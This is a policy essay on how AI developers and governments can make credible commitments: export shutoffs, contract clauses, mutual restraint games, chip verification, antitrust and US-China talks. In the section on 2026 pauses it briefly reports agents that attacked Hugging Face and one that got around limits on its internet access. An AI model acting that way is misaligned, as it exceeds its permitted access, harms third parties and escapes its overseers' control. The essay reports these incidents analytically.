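The United States has its own reasons to offer more. It is setting up a programme to sell American AI abroad, through which groups of companies can get help with financing and preferential export licences. According to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), the programme could become a significant part of Washington's dealings with other countries on AI. Buyers would find these exports more attractive if the licence came with a guarantee that the government would not interrupt service during the contract.

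Such a guarantee would need an exception for emergencies, with a clear trigger. A scoring system for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could provide one. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Washington could promise not to suspend a model abroad unless a jailbreak scored above an agreed level. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because other models could do the same things.

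Washington could also commit to trying milder measures before a shutoff. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government needs options between inaction and the 18-day shutdown. It could have given Anthropic five days to block the technique while Fable 5 stayed online, with the filter that Anthropic eventually trained as the goal from the start. Five days might be too long if someone were already using a jailbreak to attack hospitals, so a written guarantee could allow a faster suspension when there is evidence of an attack.

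### Is the kill switch real?

Reiners argues that European fears of an American "kill switch" are overblown. He sees the June order as a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak, for which export controls were the only tool available. He thinks that if the US government wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without shutting down the services of its own most profitable companies.

The order's effects at home support him. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts at the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, also lost access to the model. A government planning to pressure Europe would hardly have started by disrupting its own intelligence work. Reiners also says that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 talks. That is too strong for Fable 5, which came back within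 weeks, but closer to the truth for Mythos.

Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the French developer Mistral AI, draws the opposite lesson. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarises a column in Le Monde in which he argues that owners of closed models can raise prices, retire a version or cut access without notice. He points out that Europeans had no part in the decision to restore access after the June shutoff, writing that "nobody asked our opinion." Mensch thinks Europe should build its own frontier models, whatever the expense.

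Mistral would profit if European governments took this advice, but the best-known estimate against it is biased the other way. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American companies, commissioned research that put the cost of sovereign AI for the EU at €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion. The higher figure is roughly €26 a year per person in the EU.

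Reiners writes mainly about Washington's intentions and Mensch about its power, so both may be right. A ministry that loses its model is no better off if the cause was a hasty decision rather than coercion. Suppose a month without the model would cost the ministry $30 million, and keeping a second supplier ready would cost $1 million a year. The second supplier is worth paying for if the chance of a month-long cutoff, for any reason, is above about 3% a year. Building an entire European industry costs far more, so it needs a much stronger justification, such as a serious risk of deliberate or lasting cutoffs.

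Reiners still wants the United States to guarantee access, partly because he fears that Europeans will otherwise turn to cheap Chinese models with open weights. Viola had given a similar warning on the eve of the signing, saying that American limits could harden Europe's position by adding to fears that outsiders can switch critical technology on and off (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*).

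### What a firm can still promise

A developer can promise how it will respond to an order from its government, though it can't promise to disobey. Microsoft made the best-known promises of this kind on 30 April 2025, when its president, Brad Smith, announced a set of European commitments. They cover cloud services, but a developer could adapt them to AI models.

Microsoft said that if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, it would promptly contest the order, including in court. It promised to include this commitment in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. The commitment is sensible because Microsoft has the power to keep it and customers can see whether it does. But it doesn't guarantee that the service will continue while the courts decide.

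An AI developer that sues might also lose. Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control law from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, though a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or beyond the government's powers. A court case can easily take longer than the disruption. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating, while its separate legal fight with the Defense Department was still going on in July, months after it began. A promise to sue is most useful against a long suspension, and it may make a government think harder before ordering one.

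A developer can't easily promise customers advance notice because it may get none itself. The June order arrived late on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. Anthropic could have promised to tell customers within an hour, but not to give them the 76 days' notice that OpenAI gave Cursor. It could also have promised an automatic switch to its best unaffected model. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, so a customer whose software could switch to it would have lost some quality but kept working.

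Hosting a model abroad may not stop the developer's own government from overruling the promise. Microsoft promised that a board made up entirely of European nationals would oversee its European data centre operations under European law. Less than two months later, on 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened.

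Carniaux's answer didn't contradict the April promises, because Microsoft had promised only to resist improper demands, not to defeat every lawful one. Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities with a valid warrant or similar order can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. A European board doesn't change that if the parent company can still retrieve the data. Encryption with a key that only the customer holds protects stored files, but an AI model normally needs a document's unencrypted text to summarise it.

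A local operator gives more protection if it runs the model itself and the developer has no remote access. The developer would then have little data to hand over under an American order, and couldn't switch the model off. But the government could stop the developer from sending updates, or refuse to let it export the weights in the first place.

American rules can also apply to chips after they have been exported. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres abroad that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a data centre's owner or operator must get a licence if the centre later starts serving such companies, and existing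 centres already doing so had 90 days to obtain one.

The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department responsible had previously advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service. The rule would not stop a French hospital from running a model in Paris, but it does show that moving chips abroad, which could also serve as a form of escrow, doesn't prevent the US government from restricting access to them.

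Microsoft's last relevant promise was to store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use it if needed. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights. A 30-day deadline for depositing each new version would have been too late for Fable 5, because the order came three days after its release. The developer would have to deposit the weights before release, and would need permission to export them if they were subject to controls. The US government might grant it for an older model but refuse it for one like Mythos.

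A realistic clause for a health ministry could combine these promises:

- The developer tells the ministry about an order within one hour, unless the law forbids it.
- It moves the ministry to the best model that the order doesn't cover, at no extra charge.
- It challenges the order in court if a lawyer whom both sides chose beforehand thinks the case has a reasonable chance.
- If service doesn't return within 30 days, it refunds the remaining fees and pays for the move to another supplier.

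The payment gives the developer a reason to resist an order and compensates the ministry if the developer fails. A developer with hundreds of such customers might owe them all money at once because of something its government did, so it would probably insist on a cap or buy insurance.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

A government can use export controls to take a model away from foreigners, and it can also press a developer to allow uses the developer has ruled out. In early 2026 the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" to national security, the first time an American company had received the label. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, says this followed the company's refusal to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The two sides were still in court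 in early July.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) observed that by mid-June one government list treated Anthropic as too dangerous for the Pentagon, while another department had put it under controls because of the danger of foreign access. A foreign state could reasonably see the dispute as a costly signal. Anthropic refused a powerful customer and accepted a penalty, which a developer that cared only about revenue would have been less likely to do. The refusal is therefore more informative than an untested pledge to refuse improper government requests, which most developers can make.

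What outsiders can learn from Anthropic's refusal depends on what it refused. The company publicly objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work. Chatham House repeats reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries while the dispute continued. A rival state that fears those operations would learn from the refusal that Anthropic has principles, but not that they protect it from such operations.

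The cost to Anthropic was also smaller than it looks. Private investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, after it received the label. A reputation for standing up to the Pentagon may even have attracted some customers and employees. Patell and Guest's argument about sunk costs applies here, since a developer with bad intentions might accept a bearable loss now to gain trust it could exploit later.

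Anthropic's refusal also could not stop the department from turning to Google, OpenAI or xAI, which had received military awards alongside Anthropic in 2025. One developer's promise not to support a certain military use protects a foreign state only if the other developers also refuse or their models aren't good enough for that use.

The dispute is more encouraging for a dependent state, because it shows that at least one developer will sometimes resist its government publicly and in court. That makes a contractual promise to contest an order easier to believe. But Anthropic obeyed the June order on the day it arrived, and a developer hoping to list its shares has reasons to avoid a second fight.

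### Why rivals may see the firm as the state

A rival state may discount all of this because it doesn't believe the developer is separate from its government. The best evidence is Xiao's (2025) finding, cited by Patell and Guest, that Chinese military researchers saw American state power behind DeepMind's AlphaGo.

Chinese military researchers connected AlphaGo to American power, apparently because DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, was American, even though DeepMind was based in London and AlphaGo played a board game. They are therefore unlikely to treat a model that finds software vulnerabilities, and that American intelligence reportedly uses, as a purely private product. Xiao's evidence concerns what military researchers wrote, and political leaders may think differently. But those leaders may well rely on such researchers when judging a foreign company's intentions.

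Chinese analysts could find support for either view in the events of 2026. A company that fights its own defence ministry in court doesn't look like an arm of the state. But the US government also shut off the company's best models within hours and restored them after the company promised closer cooperation. An analyst worried about the worst case would probably give more weight to the shutdown and the promise, because they suggest what the government could do with the company in a crisis.

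A developer can reduce the suspicion somewhat by publishing its government contracts, apart from details that are properly secret, and listing the military uses it refuses, including uses against foreign countries. It could also promise to announce any change to that list before it takes effect. A secret order could make the list false, so the developer should state that the list covers only its own decisions.

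A rival state cares most about whether the US government will take over a developer's models and use them in an attack, which the developer can't control. Only the US government can promise not to do this, and it would want something in return, perhaps through the dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026.

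## How developers and states can restrain one another

If the United States promised never to use an American developer's models against China, it would expect a similar promise from China about Chinese models. Under such mutual restraint, each party gives up some freedom of action on condition that the others do too. Developers could make the same kind of agreement with one another. In both cases, each party has to decide whether holding back is worth the risk that the others won't.

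### A game with two developers

In this example, two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented numbers for what a developer gains.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer restrains | 4 | 0 |
| The developer races | 3 | 2 |

Both sides do best if both restrain themselves, but a developer that holds back while the other side races gets nothing. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the other side will hold back, its expected payoff is 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. Restraint is the better choice only if that chance is at least two-thirds.

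This is a trust dilemma, like the race that Katzke and Futerman describe, so better information can be enough to bring about restraint. A penalty for racing can also reduce the trust needed. With a penalty of 1, each side does at least as well by restraining itself if the other side is at least one-third likely to do the same.

If racing alone brings 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. No amount of trust will then stop the developer from racing, but a penalty of 2 for racing can. With that penalty, racing alone brings 3 and racing together brings nothing, so restraint is at least as good whatever the other side does. Because of the power shift problem, the penalty also has to grow with the gain from racing.

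Restraint gets harder with more competitors. Suppose a developer in the first game has four competitors, each 90% likely to restrain, and a single racer leaves everyone who restrains with nothing. If the four decide independently, the chance that all of them restrain is about 66%, just under two-thirds, so the developer should race even though it has good reason to trust each competitor.

The two games differ in whether a developer would still race if it knew that all the others had stopped, and outsiders have little evidence about that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the leading developers in the second game on the grounds that none can risk slowing down alone, but a developer that slows down alone gets 0 in both games.

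### What an agreement has to settle

Parties that want to restrain one another have to take five steps:

1. Choose what to limit.
2. Say who else must join before the limit applies.
3. Agree how each party will check the others.
4. Decide what happens after a breach.
5. Decide how a party can leave.

The limit should be on something others can measure. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, lists three candidates from Dario Amodei's proposals: the computing power used in training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but a developer can make a model more capable without using more of it. The use of AI to improve AI may matter most, but an inspector would have to work out what thousands of AI agents inside a company were doing. The parties could also agree on checkpoints. For example,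 once a model could break into software at a certain rate, it would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer took it further.

An agreement that takes effect only once others join protects each party from holding back alone, but it may never start if the condition is too demanding. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later some still haven't. Developers could instead agree that a limit applies once companies with 80% of the industry's most advanced chips have signed. They would also need protection against a newcomer that keeps advancing while they hold back, such as a right to resume development if an outside body finds that a non-member is about to overtake them.

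The simplest response to a breach is for the other parties to stop restraining themselves too. This can work even in the game where racing alone brings 5, provided they notice soon enough. Suppose the game repeats every six months for two years, for a total of four rounds. Two developers that restrain themselves throughout earn 16 each. If one races from the start and the other notices after six months and also races, the cheater earns 5 once and 2 three times, for a total of 11. If the other takes 18 months to notice, the cheater earns 17, more than it would have earned through restraint. Retaliation also fails if a single head start is enough to win permanently. In that case, the parties need to agree on a penalty in advance.

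When one of several developers breaks an agreement, ending it also punishes those that kept their word. The others might start with a milder penalty, such as making the cheat forfeit a deposit, and end the agreement only if the breach continues.

The exit terms of an agreement determine how much warning the other parties get when one leaves. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state must give three months' notice before it withdraws. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so other states had more than three years to respond, but they failed to stop it. A developer that left an AI agreement might need only months to build a much stronger model, particularly if it had kept its chips and staff ready. The notice period should therefore be longer than the time a developer would need to gain a dangerous lead, and inspections should continue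 until the period ends.

### How the parties could check

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China could check each other when either might use a state's full resources to cheat. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They propose mainly tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch, while secret data centres may be hard to find and many smaller sites can train one model together.

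| Method | How it works | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to see that none leave | It needs access to the sites and misses smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Location checks | A chip proves roughly where it is by how quickly it answers servers around the world | Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Accounting for computing time | The owner logs what its chips did, and inspectors re-run part of the work | Both sides must trust the data centre that re-runs it |
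| Limits on data links | Slow connections between groups of chips let them answer users but not train a large model together | It needs physical access, and better training methods may weaken it |
| Secure tests of a model | A protected part of the chip runs an agreed test without exposing sensitive data | Existing chips may not resist a state's attack, and the science of testing is immature |

Inspectors can rule out a forbidden training run at a data centre by accounting for enough of its computing time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95% of that time, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained, too few for a forbidden training run that needs 10 million. But ten such data centres would have 36 million unexplained chip-hours between them, enough for three forbidden runs if the owner can spread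 training across sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

Undeclared chips cause a worse problem, because inspectors can't account for how a chip was used if they don't know it exists. They would need to track each chip from the factory to its destination, and could still miss chips that a country bought or smuggled before the agreement.

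Secrecy limits the checks on declared chips too. To re-run some of a developer's work, inspectors need its code and data, which the developer wants to keep from competitors. A data centre that both the US and Chinese governments trusted to keep those secrets would solve this, but Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". Inspectors could guess what chips are doing from their electricity use without seeing any code, but this would probably be too unreliable if a government were trying to deceive them.

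Interviews and whistleblower programmes can reveal some of what hardware can't. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including claims about hidden projects. Their value depends on whether staff feel safe talking, which is one reason OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers worried evaluators.

Most of the methods need years of research before they can be used. Scher and Thiergart still believe that governments could verify many kinds of agreement soon if they wanted to badly enough, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, counting chips and putting cameras in a data centre require no breakthrough. However, they were writing in 2024 and focused on limiting large initial training runs. They warned that agreements might later need to cover the everyday running of models and the additional training that reasoning models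 rely on.

An agreement among developers in one country would be easier to check, because their government could compel access and embedded evaluators could see how a company was using AI in its own research. But a rival state might not believe what the government or the evaluators reported.

### Pauses and proposals in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which argued that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise reads the request as preparation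 for future coordination. Someone who opposes a slowdown today could therefore still sign it. Verification would take a long time to develop, so the preparation has to start well before anyone needs it.

OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work that summer, but not as part of a bargain. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning and its work on Astra after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and paused more training in September after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, without asking its competitors to do anything.

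These pauses suggest that both companies will give something up to fix a problem in their own systems. Outsiders can't infer from them that either company would hold back if its own systems seemed safe and the danger came from the race itself. A competitor that expects a pause to end in two weeks also has little reason to join it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed something closer to mutual restraint, in three steps. The first, embedded evaluators, was the only one Anthropic could take alone. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted to slow progress without halting training. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if spent on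 safety research, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. This would protect bystanders from customers who misuse a model, but it would not reassure a rival state that fears what the developer and its government can do with the model in private.

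Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noting that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If the danger comes from each company's own mistakes, each can deal with it alone, as Meta says it did. His argument fails if the least careful developer sets the pace, as Anthropic claimed when it dropped its pledge to pause.

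In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One element would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI without human control. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that they couldn't.

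In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumes he wouldn't. A foreign government could use Amodei's answer to judge how much restraint Anthropic might accept in return for the government's own. Amodei's promise to stop is also hard to rely on, because he names neither the evidence that would change his mind nor anyone outside Anthropic who would judge it.

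### What competition law allows

Competition law may forbid the agreements that would restrain developers most. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits unreasonable agreements in restraint of trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their effects, including those whose only purpose is to limit output. For others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to slow down together could fall into the first group, and its safety purpose would then probably not make it legal. Developers would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but this would not stop any of them from racing.

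On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on all the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, which would be the riskier kind of agreement (New York State Assembly, 2026). Two weeks later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had already made such an agreement and that it was illegal.

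Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged deal mainly to 12 September, when the companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Publicly endorsing an essay is not the same as making a contract, so the claim may well fail. But the case shows a risk of conditional commitments. When a developer announces that it will hold back if its competitors do, and they agree, those statements provide some of the evidence for a case against it.

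Amodei foresaw the problem, writing that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption deserve deep suspicion, because the two together could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

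OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, also thought the law already allowed legitimate cooperation on safety. They may well be right about sharing safety methods. But to slow down together, developers would have to agree on the pace of development and the timing of releases, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the existing policy on exchanging information about cyber threats doesn't necessarily cover such coordination. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether such an agreement needed special protection.

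Developers have two main ways to reduce the risk. They can describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The department was reportedly considering new guidance, but customers could still sue even if the department did not object. Developers can also ask Congress to impose the same limit on everyone, as Amodei now does. They would then not need to agree with one another, and none could opt out. Ferguson's concern about new competitors would still apply, but Congress could address much of it by limiting only the few companies with the largest training runs.

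### Washington and Beijing

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to race, and the Trump administration gave this as its reason for not slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

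Bessent's argument is strong against a unilateral pause, because in the first game a country that sees almost no chance of the other restraining itself should race. The argument is weaker against an offer to restrain American developers only if China restrains its own and lets inspectors check, because the United States could still race if China refused or cheated. The offer would be risky, though, if inspectors took so long to find a breach that China could gain a lasting lead, so its value depends on how well verification works. If both governments treat the other's refusal as certain, neither will find out whether the other would have agreed.

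In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

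The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it doesn't limit what either country may build. If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington could explain the accident before Beijing concluded that China was under attack. Beijing might not believe the explanation, but it would be more likely to if Washington had already reported smaller incidents promptly.

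President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

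This mutual promise goes beyond a similar one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not define a major operation or say how either side would check that the other was complying. If an officer took ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by AI, that would arguably count as human involvement. The promise also applies to how armed forces use AI, so it does not limit what developers on either side build.

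China would find a limit on development harder to accept because it is behind the United States. If both countries froze their computing power, the American lead would last as long as the freeze. In November, China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new American licensing rule for data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. Amodei wants both to cooperate with China on safety and to restrict the chips it can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Beijing could reasonably suspect that a slowdown on these terms was meant to keep it behind.

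Export controls can make an agreement easier to verify. Scher and Thiergart note that when fewer countries have large numbers of AI chips, fewer governments need to take part in monitoring. But the controls can also make an agreement harder to sign, so Washington might have to offer something in exchange, such as access to American models for medicine and science, or a relaxation of the controls as inspections proved reliable.

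### Treaty, sabotage or resilience

MIRI researchers, including Scher, proposed a far more demanding bargain in 2025. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify, while keeping today's safe applications available. The treaty addresses the race directly and treats both countries alike. But it would require governments to police what scientists study, which is much harder than counting chips, and to give up benefits that Amodei thinks developers can deliver safely. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for such a treaty did not exist, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that it still doesn't.

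Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in 2025 that states might restrain each other without any agreement. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly disrupt its training runs or, at the extreme, physically attack its data centres. In the game, sabotage is a penalty on racing that the rival can impose without needing anyone's trust or agreement. The three also argue that states will behave this way regardless, because no great power would wait for a rival to gain overwhelming AI.

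Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack. Each side would constantly suspect the other, and a mistake could start a war. His point about hundreds of targets applies less to secretly sabotaging one training run, which might need only a few skilled hackers. But the rival might not notice the sabotage, and then it would not be deterred from starting another run.

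Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI abroad, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and its AI industry more resilient to attack. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the two countries. The other measures are meant to make each side confident that it could survive if the promises failed.

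His strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one country control over the others. He acknowledges that a single profound threshold could make this assumption false. The assumption is also less safe if, as Amodei claims, AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, largely because it helps to build its successors. If one developer could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, its rivals might not have time to rely on resilience.

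Some kinds of resilience would also make an agreement harder to verify. Mazarr suggests that the United States could hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure to protect them from a first strike. Inspectors would then struggle to count the chips, and a rival could mistake a protected data centre for a secret project. Hardening known sites, keeping spare capacity and improving cybersecurity would protect a developer without creating these problems.

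A developer has a direct interest in which approach governments choose, because its data centres and staff would be among the first targets of sabotage. It can't promise that its government won't attack, but it can promise not to use its models to sabotage a foreign competitor. It can also offer to let inspectors count its chips if that competitor does the same. The developer should make both offers through the two governments, since a foreign inspection may need official permission and a private agreement between competitors could be challenged in court.

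## When to rely on openness and when on mutual restraint

Two developers who agree to a limit and count each other's chips to check it are combining restraint with openness. The United States did something similar on a far larger scale after the Second World War, when it was by far the strongest country and had to persuade weaker ones that they could safely depend on it. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) compares this case with the settlements of 1815 and 1919.

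A state that wins a major war can dominate other states, abandon them, or use its advantage to build an order that they accept willingly. Ikenberry argues that they will accept the order only if the winner overcomes their fears of domination and abandonment. A customer firm has similar fears about a developer, which might copy the firm's product or cut off the firm's access.

The winner can calm these fears by limiting what it can do with its power. A party that loses an election can accept defeat because the constitution stops the winner from ruling forever. In Ikenberry's account, the United States offered its allies a weaker version of this protection. It gave up some freedom of action and got an order that suited it, in which the allies cooperated without being coerced.

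### Openness and binding after 1945

Allied governments could watch American policy take shape and try to change it. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) explains that the separation of powers made it harder for one leader to turn suddenly on an ally, while the press and the opposition party kept allies informed. Allied officials could also argue their case in Washington. *The nature and sources of liberal international order* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 1999) adds that Japanese companies influenced American trade policy, although Americans had no comparable access in Japan.

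The United States also joined institutions that reduced its autonomy. NATO, founded in 1949, went further than a traditional alliance. Deudney and Ikenberry describe how its members planned their forces together, set up international commands and tried to make leaving difficult. The treaty allowed no member to withdraw for its first 20 years.

NATO wanted a West German army to help defend against the Soviet Union, but West Germany's neighbours feared one. West Germany joined the alliance in 1955 and rearmed under its command, with American troops still in Europe. France could accept a German army that was part of a larger force, and the American troops made it less likely that the United States would withdraw from Europe as it had after the First World War.

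The Bretton Woods conference of 1944 did the equivalent for money. It created the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, and most members agreed to keep their currencies close to a fixed rate against the dollar. The United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. The United States had wanted a rapid move to free trade, but Britain and other European countries feared a depression and wanted more protection for their economies. Ikenberry says the United States moved far from its original proposals because it preferred agreement to deadlock.

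The United States still kept large advantages. It began with about a third of the IMF's votes. Because other countries held dollars as reserves, it could also run up debts and print money at less cost to itself than they could. President Charles de Gaulle of France complained bitterly about this in the 1960s.

Ikenberry thinks openness and binding institutions worked together. France needed openness to follow Washington's intentions, and it needed NATO for a promise and a formal means of slowing any decision to bring American troops home. In 1815, a proposed general security guarantee failed mainly because the states couldn't bind themselves. Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended on the personal views of Tsar Alexander. Outsiders may similarly doubt that a developer controlled by a few founders can bind itself.

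### Building trust through risky steps

Governments that already trusted one another to some extent took years to negotiate NATO and the IMF. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how parties with less trust can begin to cooperate. In his account, one side takes a cooperative step that the other could exploit. The step is reassuring if a trustworthy party would take that risk to gain cooperation and an untrustworthy one would not.

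Suppose there is a 50% chance that the other side will exploit a developer's step. If it doesn't, the cooperation that follows is worth 10 to a trustworthy developer but only 4 to one that plans to cheat.

| Loss if the other side exploits the step | Expected gain, trustworthy developer | Expected gain, cheating developer | Who takes the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Both |
| 6 | 2 | −1 | Only the trustworthy one |
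| 12 | −1 | −4 | Neither |

Both the trustworthy developer and the cheat would take the small step, and neither would take the large one because it is too dangerous. Only the trustworthy developer would take a step of intermediate size, so only that step distinguishes them. If powerful AI raised the value of cheating from 4 to 40, the cheat would take every step that the trustworthy developer would, and no step of any size would distinguish them.

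Kydd applied his theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have been much less willing to do this.

Offensive realists reject this optimism. They argue that states must assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful states end up competing. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. This is evidence against offensive realism, though people in a laboratory risk far less than a government that fears for its survival.

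### Did the institutions restrain the United States?

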